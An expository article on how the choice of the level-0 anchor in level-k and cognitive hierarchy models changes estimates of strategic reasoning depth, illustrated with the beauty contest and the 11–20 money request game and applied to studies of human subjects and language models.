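# Choosing the level-0 starting point when measuring how deeply language models reason in games

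## Level-k models and the job level-0 does in them

Level-k models come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games rather than how perfectly rational players would. The models sort players by the number of reasoning steps behind their choices. A level-0 player chooses without forming any belief about the other players. A level-1 player picks the best response to level-0 players, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff if everyone else is at level 0. A level-2 player picks the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Economists built these models for human subjects, and researchers now use them to measure the strategic reasoning of language models.

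In one game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who names 22 is usually credited with two steps of reasoning, on the assumption that she expected people who give the game no thought to average 50, took two thirds of that to get 33, and took two thirds again to get 22. The count therefore depends on both her choice and the analyst's assumption that she started from 50. If she expected the unthinking players to average 33, she reached 22 in one step. If she named 22 because it is her house number, she took no steps.

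### The two games

The number-guessing game is called the beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. In the version economists now run, the player whose number is closest to *p* times the average wins a fixed prize. The multiplier *p* is common knowledge and usually 2/3. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran it with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round.

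In a Nash equilibrium no player can do better by changing only their own choice, and the beauty contest has just one, in which everybody names 0. If the highest number named is above 0, two thirds of the average must lie below it, so whoever named it would stand a better chance with something lower. Two details matter when copying the game for a language model. If players may name only whole numbers, everybody naming 1 is also an equilibrium, as Nagel notes. And with only two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is never a worse choice than any other, and a player can find it without reasoning through a chain of beliefs. Nagel's subjects started far from equilibrium. With a multiplier of 2/3, nobody named 0 in the first round, and the average was 36.7.

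Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game with simpler arithmetic in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing their request.

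The equilibrium is instead a set of probabilities under which every amount that players sometimes ask for pays the same on average. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 pays an average of 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The same calculation for 18 gives a 10 percent chance of asking for 19, and repeating it for lower amounts gives 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17, 25 percent for 16 and the remaining 25 percent for 15. Of the 108 economics students who played the game, about 74 percent asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium, and only 7 percent asked for 15 or 16, compared with 50 percent.

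### Counting steps

Level-k models are an attempt to describe play of this kind. Write $s_k$ for the choice of a level-k player, which may be a single action or a distribution over actions. Then

$$s_k = BR(s_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

where BR stands for best response. The recursion cannot start without an $s_0$, and the analyst has to supply one. That number or distribution is the anchor. When it is a single number *a*, a level-k player in the beauty contest names $a p^k$, so an anchor of 50 with a multiplier of 2/3 gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels. (Strictly, a player's own number pulls the average down a little, and in a group of fifteen the exact reply to a crowd at 50 is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects worked this out.)

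In the 11–20 game with an anchor of 20, a level-*k* player asks for 20 − *k*, down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response is to ask for 20, and the sequence repeats. A request for 20 therefore fits both level 0 and level 10, though nobody seriously interprets it as level 10.

Keynes aside, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, credit the idea to Nagel and to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, who published two papers on it in 1994 and 1995. Stahl and Wilson studied small games with a table of payoffs for each combination of choices, and in the 1994 paper they concluded that their subjects took one or two steps or played the equilibrium. Nagel put her starting point at 50 and interpreted it in two ways, as the average choice of people who pick at random from a symmetric distribution and as a number that stands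 out. These are different accounts of what an unthinking player does, but both give 50 in the beauty contest, so she did not have to choose between them.

### Mixed beliefs and noisy choices

A level-5 player in this scheme believes that every other player is at level 4, which is odd for someone who thinks so hard about other people. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, object that such beliefs drift further from the truth as the level rises. In their alternative, the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels, gets the relative proportions right, and overlooks only the players at level *k* or above. If $f(h)$ is the true share of players at level *h*, a level-k player believes that the share is

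$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}$$

for every *h* below *k*. The second expression is the Poisson distribution. It suits the purpose because each further step of reasoning becomes rarer relative to the one before, and because it has a single parameter, tau, which equals the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues found a median tau of 1.61 over 24 sets of beauty-contest data and suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for other games.

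The change of model affects the level assigned to the player who named 22. With tau at 1.5 and the anchor kept at 50, a level-1 player still names 33.3. A level-2 player believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, so they expect an average of 40 and name 26.7. Players at levels 3, 4 and 5 name 23.9, 22.8 and 22.5, and the choices at higher levels flatten out just above 22.3. An analyst who rounds to whole numbers would have to place a choice of 22 at level 5 or higher, whereas the level-k model with the same anchor places it at level 2.

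The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are more closely related than they appear. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) puts both into one recursion, with a parameter that discounts lower levels according to how far below the player they are. The recursion becomes the level-k model when discounting is so extreme that only the level immediately below counts. It becomes the cognitive hierarchy model when there is no discounting, and both models need the same starting value.

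So far every player above level 0 has responded perfectly to a belief. Quantal response relaxes that. A player still favours better choices but sometimes makes worse ones, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual logit form the probability of an action *a* is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of the action given the player's belief, and the precision λ measures how sharply the player reacts to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player approaches a perfect best response. Suppose a player in the 11–20 game is sure that the other will ask for 20. With λ at 0.1 per shekel, she asks for 19 about 54 percent of the time and for 20 about 8 percent of the time, and spreads the rest over the lower amounts. Somebody who saw only a request for 15 could not tell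 whether it came from five steps of reasoning or from one step and a slip.

Stahl and Wilson proposed a model in 1994 that combines levels with noise. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared five models on ten sets of human data from two-player games, and Stahl and Wilson's model was the best overall at predicting choices held out from the fitting. Another of the five, quantal response equilibrium, needs no level-0, but it also has no levels. In that model, each player responds noisily to the noisy responses of everyone else, and the solution is the point where all these responses are consistent with one another.

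### A group of players and a belief about them

Level-0 has two jobs in these models. It can describe the share of real people who never consider what others will do. It is also the starting belief for everyone else's reasoning, because a level-1 player expects others to play as level-0, and a level-2 player thinks level-1 players expect this. A model can use level-0 as this starting belief without assuming that any real player is level-0. Crawford and colleagues write that on their interpretation "there is no presumption that L0 players exist", and they report that the estimated share of such players is usually zero or small. The choice of level-0 still matters because every higher level is computed from it.

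In the Poisson version of the cognitive hierarchy model, level 0 always has the first job, because the formula assigns it a share $e^{-\tau}$ of players, or 22 percent when $\tau$ is 1.5. Camerer and colleagues assume that these players choose uniformly at random. They call this a placeholder assumption and make it partly so that every action has a positive probability. Otherwise, a single subject choosing an action with zero probability would make the likelihood of the whole data set zero. The level-0 share therefore also includes mistakes by people who were reasoning well. Wright and Leyton-Brown's analysis puts $\tau$ between 0.51 and 0.59, which would make 55 to 60 percent of players level 0. It is hard to believe that so many people ignored their opponent.

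The level-0 action is what a non-strategic player does, while the level-0 belief is what a strategic player thinks non-strategic players do. The two can differ. Suppose the target in a beauty contest is two-thirds of the average, and non-strategic players choose 40 on average while everyone else believes they choose 50. A level-1 player then names 33, but an analyst who used the measured 40 as the anchor would expect 27. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) accordingly reports the choices that level-0 subjects suggest separately from the elicited beliefs about level-0.

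A player can also choose the level-0 action in response to a belief about the opponent, so the action does not identify a level-0 player. When Arad and Rubinstein asked subjects to explain their choices, a typical reason for requesting 20 was that the other player was very unlikely to ask for exactly one shekel more than any lower request, so the certain maximum was the better bet.

Non-strategic behaviour is hard to define. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, warn of circularity: an analyst who includes some strategic thinking in level-0 has assumed part of what the model is meant to explain. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, define a rule of behaviour as strategic if it takes some account of the player's own payoffs and if changing only the other players' payoffs can change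 the choice it produces. Rules that reduce each outcome to a single score before choosing are non-strategic under this definition, and they include the level-0 rules Wright and Leyton-Brown know of in the literature. The definition therefore excludes some bad starting points but leaves a great many others, and it gives no way to pick a good one among them.

### A language model as a subject

To use a language model as a subject, an experimenter writes the rules of the game into a prompt and asks for a choice. The experimenter then sends the same prompt many times to get a distribution of choices, starting a fresh conversation each time so that no answer can influence the next. The spread in these answers comes from random sampling of one model under one prompt, whereas the spread in human data comes largely from differences between people.

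The spread depends partly on a setting called temperature. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while near 0 the top-scoring token is almost always chosen. If a model would answer 33 with probability 60 percent and 22 with probability 40 percent at temperature 1, and each number is a single token, then at temperature 0.2 the split becomes 88 to 12. The arithmetic is the same as in quantal response, with 1/temperature in place of λ. But the scores reflect which token is likely to come next, not payoffs, so temperature doesn't measure how precisely a player responds to incentives.

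Base and instruction-tuned models may answer the same question quite differently. A base model has learned only to continue text, so the experimenter has to present the game as a passage whose natural continuation is a number. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, so the experimenter can simply ask it. Either kind can answer at once or write out some reasoning first, in which case the final number depends on what it has written. In the experiments of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played at a temperature of 0.2, using a reasoning mode if they had one. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then extracted the values stated in the written reasoning without seeing the submitted choices, so the analyst can check each choice against them.

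Studies of language models usually infer levels from answers in the same way as studies of people. *General Social Agents* (2025), for instance, treats a request for 20 − *k* shekels as a plausible sign of a level-k thinker, which sets the level-0 request at 20. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a model retrieves a level mainly according to the category of game it recognises, instead of computing one from the specific game. If so, a model might answer 22 without having started from any number.

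### Candidates for the anchor

An analyst can take level-0 to be uniformly random, which means an average of 50 in the beauty contest and a one-in-ten chance of each amount in the 11–20 game. Level-0 can instead be a salient option, one that stands out for reasons unrelated to predicting other players, such as 50 as the midpoint of a scale or 20 as the largest sum on offer. It can favour the striking label in games with labelled options, or take messages literally in games where players exchange them. For a language model, level-0 can also be the default completion, the answer or spread of answers the model gives when nothing in the prompt calls for reasoning about other players. An experimenter can also estimate level-0 from observed choices or stated beliefs, or specify in the prompt how the non-strategic players behave.

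## How the anchor changes every estimated level

In the beauty contest, a level-*k* player names $x = ap^k$. An analyst sees the number and wants the level, so she solves for *k*:

$$k = \frac{\ln(a/x)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With an anchor of 50 and a multiplier of 2/3, a choice of 22 gives 0.821/0.405, or 2.02. Now suppose she decides that the anchor should have been *a′* instead of *a*. The new level minus the old one is

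$$k' - k = \frac{\ln(a'/x) - \ln(a/x)}{\ln(1/p)} = \frac{\ln(a'/a)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

The choice *x* cancels out, so every player's level shifts by the same amount, whether they named 5 or 45. For a multiplier of 2/3, the shifts are as follows.

| Anchor | Shift from an anchor of 50 | Level of a choice of 33 | Level of a choice of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.43 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
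| 57.6 | +0.35 | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| 66.7 | +0.71 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| 100 | +1.71 | 2.73 | 3.73 |

The rules of the game give a reason for each of the last two anchors. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so nobody has a good reason to name more than that. 100 is the natural start for someone who works down from the top of the scale, crossing out the numbers above 66.7, then those above 44.4, and so on.

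A choice of 0 has no finite level under any anchor, and a choice above the anchor has a negative level. For example, a choice of 60 has a level of −0.45 with an anchor of 50, but +0.26 with an anchor of 66.7.

Rounding also makes the shift uneven. With an anchor of 50, choices of 25 and 22 both round to level 2. Lowering the anchor to 42 moves the choice of 25 to level 1 but leaves the choice of 22 at level 2.

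### Which comparisons survive

If two people play the same game and the analyst gives them the same anchor, the difference between their levels is $\ln(x_2/x_1)/\ln(1/p)$, which does not contain the anchor. Changing the shared anchor therefore doesn't affect their ranking or the gap between them. Nor does it affect the correlation between unrounded levels and anything else the analyst has measured, such as test scores. It does change the ratio between two people's levels. The person who named 22 took twice as many steps as the person who named 33 if both started from 50, but only 1.4 times as many if they started from 100.

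If two groups start from different numbers, measuring both from the same anchor distorts the difference between their levels. Suppose people typically name 22 and a language model typically names 15. With an anchor of 50 for both, the people are at level 2.0 and the model is at level 3.0, so the model seems to reason one step further. If the model actually started from 33.3, it also took 2.0 steps, and the difference disappears. An apparent lead of *d* levels vanishes if the group in front started from a number lower by a factor of $(1/p)^d$. With $p = 2/3$, a lead of half a level vanishes if the group in front started from 41 and the other from 50.

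Changing the anchor can reverse comparisons across games, even when everyone has the same anchor, because the size of the shift depends on the multiplier. Raising the anchor from 50 to 57.6 adds 0.20 levels when the multiplier is 1/2, 0.35 when it is 2/3 and 1.34 when it is 0.9. With an anchor of 50, a choice of 15 in a game with a multiplier of 1/2 is at level 1.7, and a choice of 22 in a game with a multiplier of 2/3 is at level 2.0. The second choice therefore looks deeper, but the order reverses with any anchor below about 37.7.

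The estimated level depends even more on the anchor in games whose equilibrium lies inside the range of allowed choices. If the target is 0.7 times the sum of the average and 18, the equilibrium is 42, and each step of reasoning removes 30 percent of the remaining distance to 42. The estimate therefore depends on the distance from the anchor to the equilibrium, which is 8 for an anchor of 50 and 15.6 for an anchor of 57.6. Camerer and colleagues include a data set from this game, with an average choice of 49.5. Treated as a single choice, that average is 0.2 steps from an anchor of 50 and 2.1 steps from an anchor of 57.6.

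### What the spikes in the data can reveal

Beauty-contest choices tend to bunch, and where they bunch gives some evidence about the anchor. Nagel used an anchor of 50 and counted a choice as step *n* only if it fell within a quarter of a step of $50p^n$, where $p$ is the multiplier. For a multiplier of 2/3, this gives windows of 30–37 for step 1, 20–25 for step 2 and 13–16 for step 3. Almost half of the choices in the games with multipliers of 1/2 and 2/3 fell in the windows for steps 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. With an anchor of 42 and a multiplier of 2/3, the first two windows would be about 25–31 and 17–21, and the popular choices of 33 and 22 would fall outside both.

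But the bunches can't be used to choose between anchors that are a whole number of levels apart. With a multiplier of 2/3, anchors of 33.3, 50 and 75 predict bunches in the same places below 33.3, and differ only in how they number them. Nagel faced this problem when she tried 100 as the starting point. With a multiplier of 1/2, moving from 50 to 100 shifts the levels by exactly one, so the pattern stayed much the same with the steps renumbered. With a multiplier of 2/3, the shift is 1.71 levels, so the predicted bunches move, and the data were not concentrated only around the new ones. That difference was one of her reasons for using 2/3.

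### Multipliers above 1

If the multiplier is above 1, each step of reasoning raises the number instead of lowering it. The formula for the shift still holds, but ln(1/*p*) is negative, so a higher anchor lowers everybody's level. For example, a player who named 80 has taken fewer steps of reasoning if they started from 60 than from 50.

With a multiplier of 4/3 and an anchor of 50, a level-1 player names 66.7 and a level-2 player names 88.9. A level-3 player would name 118.5, but the highest allowed number is 100, so players at level 3 and above all name 100.

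| Anchor | Shift from an anchor of 50 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Lowest level that names 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +0.61 | 56.0 | 74.7 | 99.6 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 3 |
| 57.6 | −0.49 | 76.8 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 66.7 | −1.00 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | −2.41 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The shifts in this table apply only to choices below 100. A choice of 100 gives only a minimum level, which depends on the anchor. Nagel could rule out an anchor of 100 for this game because every level would then choose 100, which cannot explain clusters of choices at other numbers. Everybody choosing 0 is also an equilibrium when the multiplier is 4/3 and the group is large enough, but no positive anchor leads to it.

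Raising the anchor raises the estimated level when the multiplier is below 1 and lowers it when the multiplier is above 1, so data from both kinds of game constrain the anchor more than data from either alone. Nagel's subjects averaged 36.7 with a multiplier of 2/3 and 60.1 with a multiplier of 4/3. An anchor of 50 gives estimates of 0.76 and 0.64 steps. An anchor of 57.6 gives 1.11 and 0.15, and it would be strange if similar students reasoned seven times as many steps in one game as in the other. The two estimates are equal at an anchor of 49.

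This calculation treats an average as if one person had chosen it, and it assumes that people reason equally far in both games, which may be false. Camerer and colleagues estimate tau values of 0.10 and 0.00 in games with multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3, and suggest that subjects had trouble realising that they should choose very large numbers.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* writes the cognitive hierarchy model with a general starting value $s_0$. Without any discounting of lower levels, the guess of a level-*k* player is

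$$s_k = p\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} g_k(h)\,s_h$$

The weights $g_k(h)$ depend on tau and not on the starting value, so each guess is a fixed multiple of the anchor $s_0$. With tau at 1.5 and a multiplier of 2/3, the guess is 0.667 times the anchor at level 1, 0.533 times at level 2 and 0.478 times at level 3. Raising the anchor from 50 to 57.6 therefore moves the level-2 guess from 26.7 to 30.7. The average guess across the whole population is also a fixed multiple of the anchor, 0.67, which gives 33.5 for an anchor of 50.

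Analysts usually estimate tau from an observed average. If they raise the anchor, they must also raise tau to bring the predicted average back down. The increase in tau varies from group to group, because the predicted average falls more and more slowly as tau rises. The table gives the tau that reproduces two invented averages in a large crowd with a multiplier of 2/3.

| Anchor | Tau if the average guess is 40 | Tau if the average guess is 25 |
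|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.15 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| 57.6 | 1.35 | 3.42 |
| 66.7 | 1.97 | 4.10 |

Reducing the anchor from 50 to 42 lowers the first group's estimate by 0.63 steps and the second group's by 0.77. The groups keep the same ranking because a lower average always requires a higher tau, but the gap between them grows from about 1.9 to about 2.1 as the anchor rises. In the level-k model, the gap between choices of 40 and 25 is 1.16 under every anchor.

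When the multiplier is below 1, the model also cannot produce an average above its anchor. Camerer and colleagues report that students at Pasadena City College averaged 54.2 in a two-person beauty contest. With uniformly random level-0 players, the model's closest prediction was 49.5, with tau set to zero.

With a multiplier above 1, tau moves in the opposite direction, as levels do. In the game with a multiplier of 1.3, the average choice was 150.0, the same average that uniformly random players would produce, so the estimated tau was zero. If people who gave the game no thought had in fact averaged 140, the same data would give a tau of roughly a quarter. The estimate of zero steps therefore depends on the anchor being right as well as on the subjects being confused.

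### A point at 50 and a uniform spread

An anchor fixed at 50 and a uniform spread from 0 to 100 give the same levels in a large group, because the average of many random choices is close to 50.

Even there, the reasons for naming 33 differ. The prize is fixed and goes to the closest number. If everybody else names 50, a player wins with anything between 16.7 and 50, and 33.3 is only the most natural of many best responses. If the others are spread over the whole scale, some will name numbers near 33.3 by chance, and the player has to be closer than they are to win.

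In small groups, the two assumptions lead to different best choices. A player whose only opponent is sure to name 50 wins with any number below 50. If the opponent chooses at random instead, the player's chance of winning rises as their number falls, so 0 is the only best choice.

With three players the calculation is longer. The highest number never wins. The lowest number wins if the highest is less than 1.25 times the sum of the other two, and otherwise the middle number wins. If the two opponents choose at random, a player who names 100*x*, with *x* no higher than 0.4, wins with probability

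$$0.2 + 4x - 7.75x^2$$

This is greatest at *x* = 0.258, so the best choice is about 26, which wins 72 percent of the time. Camerer and colleagues' fitted model likewise has 26 as the most common guess in their three-player games. If both opponents name 50, a player hits the target exactly by naming 28.6, which allows for the player's own effect on the average. A player who takes one perfect step from the uniform assumption and names 26 would get a level of 1.6 from the formula at the start of this section.

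The assumptions also differ when an analyst estimates the share of players at each level. The usual method assigns each level *k* a share $\alpha_k$ and a distribution of choices $P_k$, and looks for the shares that maximise the likelihood

$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \alpha_k P_k(x_i)$$

In an invented example, ten choices from a large beauty contest with a multiplier of 2/3 are 8, 22, 22, 33, 33, 33, 41, 50, 50 and 74. Level 1 always chooses 33, and level 2 always chooses 22. If level-0 players choose uniformly among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, only they can produce the 8, the 41, the 74 and both 50s. Those are half of the choices, but the estimated level-0 share is slightly higher, at 51 percent, because a random player will occasionally choose 22 or 33 as well.

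If level-0 players name exactly 50, the guesses of 8, 41 and 74 have zero probability, so the analyst has to add some noise. She can add a separate random type or assume that players at every level occasionally choose at random. The likelihood is the same either way, but the reported shares differ.

| Assumption about level-0 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Random type or error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
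| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 51% | 29% | 19% | none |
| Exactly 50, plus a separate random type | 20% | 30% | 20% | 31% |
| Exactly 50, plus errors at every level | 29% | 43% | 29% | 31% of choices |

Percentages are rounded. The average level is 0.7 in the first row and 1.0 in the last, even though the choices are the same and levels 1 and 2 correspond to the same numbers in every row.

A level-0 modeled as a point at 50 with noise fits the data better than a uniform level-0, with a log-likelihood of −27.4 rather than −33.3, though it uses one extra parameter. It fits better because two people in ten would be unlikely to land on exactly 50 if they were choosing at random. But we can't tell from the likelihood whether the person who named 74 is a non-strategic player or a strategic one who made a mistake.

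### The 11–20 game under both anchors

Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game partly to avoid this dependence. If the other player asks for 20, the best choice is 19, which pays 39. If the other player chooses uniformly at random, 19 is still best. It pays 19 + 20/10 = 21 on average, while 18 and 20 each pay 20 and lower requests pay less. So 19 is the level-1 choice under either assumption, 18 is level 2, 17 is level 3, and so on. In the abstract of an earlier version of the work, Arad describes the level-k choices as "invariant to the two prominent level-0 specifications", by which she means randomisation and attraction to salience.

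Quite a few other anchors also lead to 19. Arad and Rubinstein calculate that 19 beats a lower request unless the other player is sufficiently more likely to ask for one more than that request than to ask for 20. The difference must exceed 5 percentage points for 18 to beat 19, 10 for 17, 15 for 16, and so on. For 19 to beat 20, the other player must also ask for 20 at least 5 percent of the time.

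A request for 20 is the level-0 choice with an anchor of 20, but only one of ten equally likely level-0 choices with a uniform anchor. As Levin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, a request for 19 also fits level 11 under either anchor, because the sequence repeats.

Estimated shares are as sensitive to the anchor here as in the beauty contest. Arad and Rubinstein put level 0 at exactly 20, allowed levels up to 3 and added random errors. They estimated that 5 percent of their subjects were at level 0, with an error rate of 32 percent. Refitting their published percentages with a uniform level 0 and no separate errors puts about 37 percent at level 0. A referee for Levin and Zhang thought that 30 to 40 percent of the players in the same data looked like level 0.

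Noisy responses weaken the agreement further. Asking for 19 is worth 19 shekels more than asking for 20 if the level-0 player asks for 20, but only 1 shekel more if the level-0 player chooses at random. In the logit model with a precision of 0.1 per shekel, a level-1 player asks for 19 about 54 percent of the time under the first anchor and only 14 percent under the second. An analyst who fits such a model will get different levels from the two anchors.

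Many anchors produce the same levels in the 11–20 game because its best responses change only when beliefs cross a threshold. Other games with few options also have thresholds, and crossing one can change every player's estimated level. In an example from Levin and Zhang, two players each choose Dove or Hawk. Two Doves get 30 each, two Hawks get nothing, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 70 and leaves the Dove 20. Hawk is the better choice against a random opponent, so level 1 plays Hawk, level 2 plays Dove, and the levels alternate from there. Hawk stops being better once the chance of meeting a Dove falls below one third. An analyst who thinks non-strategic players choose Dove only 30 percent of the time would therefore assign Dove to level 1 and Hawk to level 2.

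## The case for uniform randomness

A uniform level-0 player is equally likely to choose any option, so the analyst has no parameter to estimate and applies the same rule to every game. If level-0 is instead anchored on a salient option, the analyst must decide which option stands out in each game, and other analysts may disagree.

The rule also works in games where nothing stands out. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C and receive these payoffs.

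| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 |

The letters labeling the actions have no meaning and no payoff is far above all the others, so it is hard to say what an unthinking player would pick. A uniform anchor resolves this by assuming that level 0 picks each action with equal probability. C pays the most on average against such an opponent, so level 1 chooses C. The best response to C is B, so level 2 chooses B. The best response to B is A, so level 3 chooses A, and then the sequence repeats.

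The claim that nothing needs deciding is slightly too strong, because the result depends on how the experimenter divides up the options. If she split B into four equivalent options, a uniform player would choose one of them two thirds of the time, and a level-1 player would switch from C to A.

Uniform randomness is also the usual assumption in research on people, so using it for a language model allows comparison with existing human estimates. Wright and Leyton-Brown used it throughout their comparison of models of human play, on 13,863 choices in 142 games. Their detailed results put tau between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99 percent probability, which implies that 47 to 50 percent of players are at level 0. (Their introduction gives an inconsistent interval of 0.51 to 0.59.) A tau fitted to a language model under a different level-0 assumption could not be compared with theirs.

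### Which rules are free of strategy

Another argument for uniform play is that it cannot contain any hidden strategic reasoning. It meets Wright and Leyton-Brown's formal definition of nonstrategic behavior, but so do many other rules.

They treat a rule of behaviour as a function that takes any game and returns probabilities for one player's actions. A strategic rule must respond to both the player's own payoffs and other players' payoffs, but both conditions are weak. The first requires the rule to give different probabilities in two games only if the same action is the best one in one game, whatever the other players do, and worse than some alternative in the other game, whatever they do. The second requires only one pair of games in which changing other players' payoffs alone changes the probabilities.

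Uniform play fails both conditions, but failing either is enough to make a rule non-strategic.

Rules that choose using a single score for each outcome always fail at least one of the conditions for strategic behavior. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to exclude scores that encode several payoffs in one number, as 3.07 could encode a 3 and a 7, because otherwise every rule could work from a single score. They prove that, among rules that meet the condition on a player's own payoffs, the non-strategic ones are exactly those that can work from a single score.

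A rule that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs illustrates the proof. Suppose Up always pays the player 3 and the opponent 1, while Down always pays the player 1 and the opponent 3. Both sums are 4, so the rule is indifferent. Swapping the payoffs of Up and Down changes the player's better action but leaves the rule indifferent. The rule therefore fails the condition on own payoffs, even though it uses the opponent's. Any score that genuinely mixes the two players' payoffs must be equal for some pair of outcomes that pay the player differently, so the same construction shows that it fails too.

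The table applies uniform play and four other non-strategic rules to the game with options A, B and C.

| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomness | any | C | B | A |
| Highest possible payoff | A | C | B | A |
| Best worst case | B | A | C | B |
| Smallest possible regret | C | B | A | C |
| Highest joint payoff | A or B | C | B | A |

Regret here means the difference between what a player received and what they would have received from the best response to the opponent's actual choice. A player who minimises regret must work out the best response to each action the opponent might take. The rule is still non-strategic, because the player never considers which of those actions the opponent would want to take.

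So the definition permits level-0 rules other than uniform randomness, and the choice of rule can change the level assigned to a player. A player who chooses B is at level 2 if level-0 players choose uniformly at random, but at level 1 if they minimise regret. Wright and Leyton-Brown also prove that combinations of such rules are non-strategic under a similar restriction on scores, so a level-0 model can draw on several features of a game. Even equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, can be calculated from one player's payoffs. A rule that treated every game as zero-sum and played that equilibrium would therefore count as non-strategic.

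Under this definition, level 1 is also non-strategic when the anchor is uniform, because a player who expects random play only has to average their own payoffs for each option and can ignore the opponent's. Strategic reasoning therefore begins at level 2. An analyst could equally use "choose the option with the highest average payoff" as the level-0 rule, which would lower every level from 1 upwards by one. A level-1 estimate from a uniform anchor is not evidence that a language model considered what its opponent wanted.

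### Uniform level-0 in CHBench

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied the uniform anchor to six language models, all since superseded. The models played four classic two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and eleven with randomly generated payoffs. Ten of the 15 games had two actions per player and five had three. Each pair of models played 30 rounds of a game, swapping roles if the game was asymmetric, for a total of 14,400 choices. In the baseline condition, the prompt listed the payoffs, gave no history of earlier rounds, and told the model to return only a number.

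Liu and colleagues fitted a level-k model, with a separate error rate for each level above 0, and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy model with no errors except random play at level 0. Both models need a maximum level, which is 3 in the main results. The table also gives the Poisson results for two other maximums.

| Model | Mean level, level-k, levels 0–3 | Poisson, levels 0–2 | Poisson, levels 0–3 | Poisson, levels 0–4 |
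|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's estimate nearly triples as the cap rises, even though its choices stay the same. Liu and colleagues used levels 0 to 3 because adding level 4 barely improved the fit, and they warn against comparing means across caps. The estimates are probably unstable partly because most of the games have only two actions. When the levels alternate between two actions, levels 1 and 3 predict the same choice, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the predictions.

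GPT-4o's 1.25 and the human tau of 0.70 to 0.76 both start from uniform randomness, but they come from different games, and the human model has no cap. These differences weaken the argument from comparability, and the two figures don't justify concluding that GPT-4o reasoned further than people did.

Liu and colleagues regard the method as robust because each model's estimated level varied little across opponents. This is unsurprising in the baseline condition, since the prompt did not describe the opponent. When they added a record of previous rounds, the estimated level rose for all six models in both fits. The record shows how the opponent has played, so a model no longer needs to start from a uniform guess, and some of the rise may be learning rather than deeper reasoning.

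### Predicting people in games with no obvious anchor

The strongest practical case for a uniform anchor comes from *General Social Agents*. In it, Manning and Horton created 883,320 variants of the 11–20 game by changing the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, so that some games rewarded matching the other player and others rewarded undercutting them. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and analysed the choices of 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, with each person playing one game.

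They would have preferred a level-k model with an obvious level-0 choice as a benchmark, but found no mechanical way to identify that choice across so many games. The highest number is a natural starting point in the original game, but much less so when the bonus depends on choosing some other number. So they used the cognitive hierarchy model with level-0 players who choose uniformly at random, and set tau to 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues had suggested. This gave a prediction for every game without using data from the new games.

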